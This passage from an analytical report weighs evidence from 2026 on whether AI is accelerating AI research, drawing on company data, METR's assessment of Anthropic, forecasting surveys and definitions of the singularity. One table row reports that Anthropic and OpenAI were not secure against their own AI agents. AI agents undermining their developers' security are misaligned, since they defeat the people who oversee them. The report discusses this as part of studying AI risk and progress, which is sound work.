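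This filtering is reasonable if the 1.7 is right. But when a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the model or the observation may be badly wrong, and keeping only the few runs that match doesn't show which one. The 1.7 is uncertain, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, because METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. The AI Futures Project could not say with confidence why its model had failed.

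### Scenario and events

The main dates in *AI 2027* are still in the future, but the dates for many of its smaller predictions have passed. The AI Futures Project judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 it had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. The tasks that AI completes with an 80% success rate in the scenario are more than 100 times as long as those it completes at that rate inside either company.

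| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automation transforms coding in early 2026 | Close to what happened, in the forecasters' view |
| China concentrates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| The best Chinese models trail by about six months | They trailed by about seven |
| The leading company can keep out crime syndicates and disloyal staff | Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure against their own AI agents |
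| AI speeds up AI research | Behind schedule in August; five months ahead in November, on METR's figures |
| AI completes ever longer research tasks | Far shorter tasks at OpenAI and Google, according to Naam |

The last two rows measure different things, although they seem to conflict. METR's estimate mainly concerns how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-defined tasks, while Naam's comparison concerns the length of the messy, real-world tasks that AI can finish at two other companies. AI could speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks well, but the take-off in *AI 2027* also requires a superhuman researcher that can manage whole projects without people.

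### The inputs still in dispute

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disagrees more fundamentally. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but became less comfortable with the conclusions people were drawing from them.

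One of his objections concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. The AI Futures Project treats this step as more progress of the same kind. People who expect it to take longer usually believe that AI will lack enough data from other fields, and evidence about AI research at Anthropic doesn't count against that belief. This is the strongest objection to forecasts of general superintelligence in 2027, but it doesn't apply to the forecast of a superhuman researcher.

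His other objections concern why Anthropic sped up, and he tests them by changing inputs in a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI makes researchers work seven times as fast, overall progress becomes about 1.6 times as fast, close to the AI Futures Project's 1.7. If it makes them only 1.3 times as fast, as Tadepalli infers from a survey of OpenAI's researchers, overall progress speeds up by just 10% to 12%. If the computing power for experiments grows at twice its usual rate, with no extra help from AI, overall progress speeds up by 24%.

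Tadepalli expects Anthropic to have expanded its experiments, because additional computing power is more valuable when researchers are more productive. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause of the acceleration, but not for experiments. If much of the acceleration came from extra chips, the feedback loop is weaker than the November forecasts assume, and progress would slow once Anthropic could no longer add chips so quickly.

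## Evidence from inside AI companies and from outside tests

AI companies hold most of the records that could show whether AI is already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic and OpenAI each published some of theirs in 2026. The figures mainly cover how much of the companies' work AI does and how much work gets done. Both can rise steeply without models improving any faster, and there is less evidence about how fast models are improving.

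### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the company's production software in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, just before the coding agent Claude Code came out. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude. The figure is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and ordinary programs, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. Company leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

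In September, Anthropic added a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model then graded that work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

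By August, Claude led 26% of the work in this sense, and none of it had reached AL5. Chan and colleagues give the March figure as 1%, and IT之家 reports less than 1% for February.

Work counts towards the 26% only if AI leads it rather than collaborates on it, so a modest improvement can add many tasks to the count at once. In August, more than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or higher. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful in five months. Claude also assigned the grades, which don't measure whether the work got done faster or better.

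OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, measures the use of agents more directly. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less total time than humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff.

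Running time does not measure how much agents accomplish, because eight hours spent on a hopeless approach add as much to the total as eight hours spent solving the problem. OpenAI therefore also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, where it could determine the outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

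OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. More chips would have allowed this even without better agents, and OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had grown significantly. Researchers now ask one another for technical help less often. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

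OpenAI concluded that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning AI that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. High-level planning is still a tiny part of what its agents produce. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but it gives no estimate of how much faster its models are improving and expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

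Chan and colleagues also quote a broader statement from Google, which gives no numbers. According to the statement, Google's staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, though how much they rely on it depends on the task. Such wide use is compatible with almost any rate of progress.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but they didn't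 save Anthropic four years of work, because no one was going to spend that long on them.

Writing code is also only part of research, so the slower parts limit how much AI coding can speed it up. Researchers still have to share a limited supply of chips. At Anthropic, Claude already writes code faster than people can review it, and staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, takes a more optimistic view of the eightfold increase in code. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The argument has some merit, because engineers would have little use for eight times as much code if the rest of their work had not grown too. But the conclusion depends on the assumption about quality, which some of Kwa's colleagues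 dispute.

Staff estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the use of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are known to be bad at this kind of estimate.

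People who agree on how much AI raises researchers' productivity can still disagree about how much it speeds up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research guesses about 5 times faster, and puts the AI Futures Project's model at about 8 times. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, which implies about 40 times. If researchers really were four times as productive, AI progress would be nearly twice as fast by Redwood Research's guess but barely faster by Anthropic's estimate.

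### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct outside evidence of an acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which prompted the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

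The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR's overall judgement allows a wider range, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

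The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Summaries can easily omit this limit, such as the one by AP (2026), which described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate also relies partly on models that outsiders have never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. That reading is hard to defend when the newest internal models are included.

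METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

An acceleration of this size can happen without automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, nearly a year before Claude Code existed. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. METR's comparison starts at about the same time, so the doubling METR found was in addition to this speedup.

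METR's view that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is therefore separate from the finding that there is an acceleration, and weaker. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and a caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed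 that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI systems attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that relates each system's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon means the system has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the system might finish it in ten minutes.

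METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's updated figures, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. It cautions that the tasks involve only coding, which AI companies focus on, but notes that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up in 2024.

The gains don't get steadily faster from one model to the next. In Anthropic's summary of METR's results, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The first increase was about 4.5 doublings and the second was 3. Three models are a small sample, but they show that a doubling time shorter than the old seven months doesn't prove that progress is still accelerating.

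The measure also can't give a precise reading for models stronger than Claude Mythos Preview unless METR adds longer tasks. METR found that this model had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what it could measure with its existing tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to create because METR needs skilled people to spend days or weeks completing them. A time horizon could even become infinite while ability stayed finite, so a very steep rise is hard to interpret.

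### Trials with and without AI

Time horizons measure only what AI can do alone. METR tested how much it helps people in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Before starting, the developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

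The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the 19% figure is no guide to the current effect. The more lasting finding is that skilled people can misjudge whether AI has made them faster or slower. Anthropic's staff may have misjudged their fourfold gain in the same way, although it would be hard to perceive a gain that large if there were none.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but couldn't get a reliable result. Some people online described the outcome as an 18% gain in productivity, but METR itself considered the data too compromised, largely because developers relied on AI so much that they would not work without it (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). If the people who benefit most refuse to join the group without AI, the trial will tend to underestimate the benefit. Developers who run several agents at once are also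 hard to time.

### Choosing the next experiment

If AI writes the code and runs the experiments, people are left mainly with choosing which experiments to run. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. The test also doesn't measure how well Claude chooses what to work on, because Anthropic set the goal in advance.

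Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research, using real sessions from early 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which was given the rest of the session, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Suggestions from the best model available in November 2025 were rated better 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the best model available in April 2026.

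These were moments when the person had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore be a useful second opinion for a researcher who is going wrong, even if it isn't a better researcher overall.

In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents designed every experiment themselves to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

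The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people, so the comparison favors the agents. Humans also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### Has the singularity begun?

Several AI company leaders have made claims that go further than these measurements. Axios collected their statements in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (summer 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk wrote, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential".

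Whether Altman and Musk are right depends on the definition of the singularity. Axios describes it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is the easiest definition in the table to meet.

| Definition | What has to happen | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines accelerate their own evolution | AI speeds up AI progress | Probably true at Anthropic |
| Intelligence explosion, in the looser sense | Years of progress fit into months or less | About two years of progress in one year at Anthropic |
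| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips | Not shown, since both kept growing |
| Vinge's Singularity | Somebody creates greater-than-human intelligence | Superhuman at some work, below skilled people at other work |
| Christiano's slow take-off | World output doubles within four years | Output growing by about 3% a year |
| Mathematical singularity | A quantity becomes infinite | No |

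Altman's statement is reasonable under the first definition and false or premature under the others. Musk's reason doesn't support his claim. Computers have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, and being superhuman at many things satisfies Vinge's definition only if those abilities add up to a mind that surpasses people overall. Hassabis claims less, because his foothills metaphor implies that the singularity is still ahead, but it doesn't specify how far away the singularity is or what would count as reaching it.

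Amodei's term is the most precise and the most modest, because an exponential curve never becomes infinite. If METR is right, the term may understate progress at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, because exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and METR found that Anthropic's rate of improvement had roughly doubled. The term still fits if progress continues steadily at the new rate.

The looser definition of an intelligence explosion sets no threshold, so an advocate could stretch it to argue that making two years of progress in twelve months already qualifies. In September, Chan and colleagues still judged the gains too small to cause an explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues found them below the 15% threshold, but METR had not yet published its assessment.

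### Measurements that would show acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues list the most useful data companies could share: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on such measures, because companies' voluntary figures are incomplete and hard to compare.

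Growth in efficiency is the most important measure, but it has to be read alongside growth in inputs. Suppose a company's algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year and now become nine times as efficient, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. If its research staff and chips for experiments are growing no faster than before, better AI is a likely explanation, but if it has also sharply increased its computing power for experiments, much of the gain may come from the extra chips. Tadepalli questions whether Anthropic's acceleration came from better AI or from added inputs, and the published figures aren't enough to settle it.

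A company could measure AI's contribution more directly by giving its newest model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others. Everyone would still have AI, so people would have less reason to refuse to take part than in METR's trial. The company could then compare how much each group improved training efficiency, instead of counting lines of code or asking people how productive they felt.

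A single speed-up could be either a one-off gain or part of a feedback loop, so the measurement would have to be repeated with each generation of models. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at 1.9 times the old rate, AI has made the company's progress faster but still steady. If the rate rises again with each new model while staff and chips grow no faster than before, the feedback loop is getting stronger.

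## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Company records show how much AI contributes to AI research today, but not whether that help will lead to an intelligence explosion, so several groups have asked researchers and forecasters what they expect. Their answers vary with where they work and, to a surprising degree, with how the question is worded.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

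Field and colleagues sought interviewees who had thought about the subject. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, including some for people likely to disagree. The interviews are therefore a good source of arguments but a poor guide to how common each opinion is among AI researchers.

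Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the others. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, then whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Limits on computing power came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble coming up with the ideas.

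Participants from AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while university researchers more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. All the company participants said the subject was regularly discussed at work. One PhD student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The participants offered several explanations for this divide. Company researchers see progress firsthand and have watched earlier objections fail. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. University researchers remember decades of broken promises about AI and work in a culture that rewards criticism.

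Events since the interviews favour the company researchers' views, at least on coding. One of them assumed that time horizons would double every four months and thought 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away. On that schedule, the best models would have reached roughly five to eight hours by April 2026. METR put that month's best model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

The definitions Field and colleagues used make the answers harder to interpret. They described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth". But exponential growth doesn't require each round to be faster, so a participant could expect exponential growth without expecting the rounds to speed up. Field and colleagues also counted any AI that contributes meaningfully to building leading models as automating AI research, and AI was already contributing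 in that way by 2026.

The totals also depend on how one reads the transcripts. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. In the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 held the looser expectation that such systems would increasingly stay inside companies or governments. One author did most of the classification alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts.

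### The AI Impacts surveys

A much larger survey covers people who had mostly not thought hard about the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers that 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues gave in October 2023. Each received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording.

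In one question, respondents rated how likely they found an argument to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could, in less than five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. Of the 299 people who answered, 9% chose "quite likely", 20% "likely", 24% "about even chance", 24% "unlikely" and 23% "quite unlikely".

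The median answer therefore gave an even chance that the argument is correct, not that an intelligence explosion will happen. The argument assumes that AI does nearly all research, and it says only that the feedback loop "could" cause an explosion. Someone might accept the argument and still think that an explosion will probably never happen.

The other two questions were about what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

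| Outcome | Number of answers | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological improvement worldwide speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 298 | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 282 | 10% | 60% |

These figures are weaker evidence against a fast take-off than they appear, because both questions cover only the period after high-level machine intelligence arrives. By then, machines must already beat people at every task, including AI research. If automated research does cause an explosion, much of it could happen before the period the questions cover.

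The medians for what would happen after high-level machine intelligence have hardly changed since AI Impacts first asked in 2016, when the only difference was that the 60% was 50%. The expected arrival date has moved much more. Researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

AI Impacts also asked how much slower the past decade of AI progress would have been with only half as much of various inputs, which bears on whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. Respondents thought progress would have slowed more if computing costs had fallen half as much than if researchers had put in half the effort.

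AI Impacts has since published a newer round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which again found that researchers expected advanced AI sooner than before. But the survey is from 2024, before coding agents became common in AI companies, so neither round reflects what researchers think now that AI writes most of the code at companies such as Anthropic.

### How wording changes the answers

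AI Impacts asked some participants when machines would outperform people at every task and others when machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Some participants gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, while others gave the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Any single date quoted from the survey therefore depends on how the question was asked, which people who quote one usually don't mention.

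Respondents to the question about occupations also named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume the opposite. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may be automated before most other work, because it happens mainly on computers, often has clear measures of success and is the work AI companies know best. The respondents may have been right about the hardest parts of research, or they may have found it hard to imagine machines replacing them.

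### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had earned that title through accurate predictions on other subjects. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked them whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

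The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought the most likely source of a rapid acceleration was improvements made after a model's main training, and neither expected much from faster growth in computing hardware.

METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. METR concluded that this evidence would settle most of the disagreement. Nearly all of that convergence comes from the superforecasters changing their forecasts. Taken at face value, the experts' figure means they thought AI could beat people at month-long research and still have only a one in five chance of tripling the pace of progress. With eight respondents, the figure may be due to chance, and METR warns that some of its medians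 are fragile.

The question remains open because the last two-year period that could count is 2027 to 2028. The acceleration would have to begin by January 2027, and it may already have begun. Epoch AI found that scores on its capabilities index started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, just after the baseline period. METR's later assessment of Anthropic found a further 1.9-fold increase in pace, or 1.4-fold with all developers' models included. Multiplying these increases gives roughly 3.5 times the old pace for Anthropic and 2.7 times for all developers.

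Both medians now look too low, although this calculation is crude. Index points may not track effective compute, and the faster pace would have to last for two years.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what a rapid acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate of the probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. They still disagreed when they assumed a tenfold acceleration of AI progress. Experts generally took rapid acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything people can. Superforecasters were divided about that and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

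### A panel that has underestimated AI

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first forecasts, which were mostly far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

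*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These famous mathematical problems each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

At least one forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* has already proved far too cautious. In the survey it covers, from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast, though the test has only fifteen problems, so each is worth almost seven points. In earlier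 research by the institute, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three other tests.

The panel's business forecasts are also hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion by 2030. The median expert expected the market value per employee of leading AI companies to grow by about 40% by the end of that year, from $14.2 million to $20 million. The increase would probably be much larger if automated researchers were making years of progress in months. The panel has underestimated test scores, but that doesn't prove it is wrong about take-off, since scores can rise quickly without much effect on research or the economy.

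*Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, wrongly presented 23% as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress. The figure was their estimate of the share of the panel that would choose that description. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the post after readers pointed out the error.

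### The statement by Chan and colleagues

The paper that Chan and colleagues published in September 2026 also presents expert opinion, but its 22 co-authors agreed on a text instead of answering a questionnaire. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the most influential researchers in machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

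They agree that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and that governments should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. They consider an intelligence explosion possible and think it could bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades. It could also happen faster than society can adapt, weaken human control of AI and give whoever leads it power that nobody else can check. They want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways to steer or slow automated research, and prepare for the consequences.

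The paper gives no probability or date for an explosion. It calls the technical evidence preliminary and partly mixed, and says that nobody has data on which research tasks will resist automation. It acknowledges that even defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one is hard. It also leaves the choice of policy fairly open, presenting most of its proposals as things that governments "should consider". It warns that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

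The emphasis on visibility matches the interviews, where almost everyone favoured more transparency but people disagreed about fixed limits on AI research. Agreement on transparency is more useful than a shared forecast, because better information would help whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming.

### Who answers and what they stand to gain

The 2023 survey's response rate was 15%, close to the 14% of invited researchers who agreed to an interview, but AI Impacts did much more to avoid a biased sample than the interview study did. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", participants were paid, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to take part and expected human-level AI sooner, so the survey's dates were probably slightly later than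 a representative sample would have given.

The weakness of a broad sample is that most people in it are guessing. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. The interviews and the METR pilot suffer from selection bias instead, since people who spend years thinking about an intelligence explosion often do so because they already consider it likely.

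Financial interest is hardest to allow for among AI company staff, because talk of an imminent intelligence explosion can attract investors, as interview participants themselves pointed out. But some of the co-authors from AI companies are asking governments to consider compulsory reporting and outside audits of their own employers, so advertising seems an unlikely motive. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth helped write the paper and had also helped develop the models of an intelligence explosion it relies on, so their support does not independently confirm those models. Funders that back work on AI risk, including Open Philanthropy, paid for the AI Impacts research, although AI Impacts says such funding is easy to find, so it has little reason to please them.

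Past predictions have erred in both directions, so they offer no simple way to correct for all this. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, which was too early, while recent panels have underestimated progress on tests. An earlier poll, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave even odds of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050. That range includes the 2023 median, but the AI Impacts surveys in between gave 2060 or 2061. The agreement between two polls a decade apart is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

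Expert opinion can still show that some people in the field take an intelligence explosion seriously. To learn more from it, forecasters have to combine questions about the distant future with questions whose answers will soon be known. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panellists who best predict near-term results and examine their views on other topics. Their views on take-off would deserve more weight than the median, though skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting a process nobody has seen.

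## Translation speed and other measures of closeness to a singularity

In 2022, the Italian company Translated claimed to have found a date for the singularity using its own business records, rather than people's opinions as surveys do. Its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, told a machine translation conference that AI was approaching the singularity and that the company had measured how fast. Professional translators were spending less and less time correcting machine translations, and the decline was nearly linear. If it continued, machines would match the best human translators within several years.

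Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines the singularity as the point where top professionals spend no longer checking a machine's translation than checking a colleague's translation that needs no changes. This is a much narrower event than the singularity of Vinge or Kurzweil.

### Time to Edit

Translated's measure, Time to Edit, is the time a translator spends checking and correcting a machine translation, divided by the number of words in the original. A translator who spends 40 seconds on a 20-word sentence has a Time to Edit of 2 seconds per word. The company's target is 1 second per word, roughly how long a top professional takes to check a translation that is already good enough.

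The data come from more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelance translators using Matecat, Translated's editing software. The average editing time fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds by the end of 2022, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). TNW reported that the company expected the average to reach 1 second in around five years. An earlier press release from Translated (2022) gave about six years.

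Time to Edit has several strengths. It times professionals at their ordinary work, so it counts the minute a translator might need to understand a one-character mistake. Most automatic scores hardly penalise such a mistake because they compare the machine's wording with a reference translation. Translated also points out that no earlier claim about translation quality was based on anything close to its 2 billion segments. An observer could also check whether the end point had been reached, which is not true of most definitions of the singularity.

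The company filtered the data heavily, though. It kept only jobs into six major European languages and left out large customers, whose customised systems do far better than average. It also dropped sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word and sentences that the translator didn't change.

Leaving out unchanged sentences hides some of the machine's improvement, because a better machine produces more of them. Suppose half of all sentences need no changes and take 1 second per word to check, while the other half take 3 seconds per word to edit. The average is 2 seconds over all sentences and 3 over the edited ones. If the machine improves until nine sentences in ten need no changes, the overall average falls to 1.2 seconds, but the average for edited sentences is still 3. Correcting a sentence takes longer than checking it, so the average for edited sentences will probably level off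 above 1 second however good the machine becomes. Machines could therefore match top translators before the company's graph showed it.

### Whether the trend held

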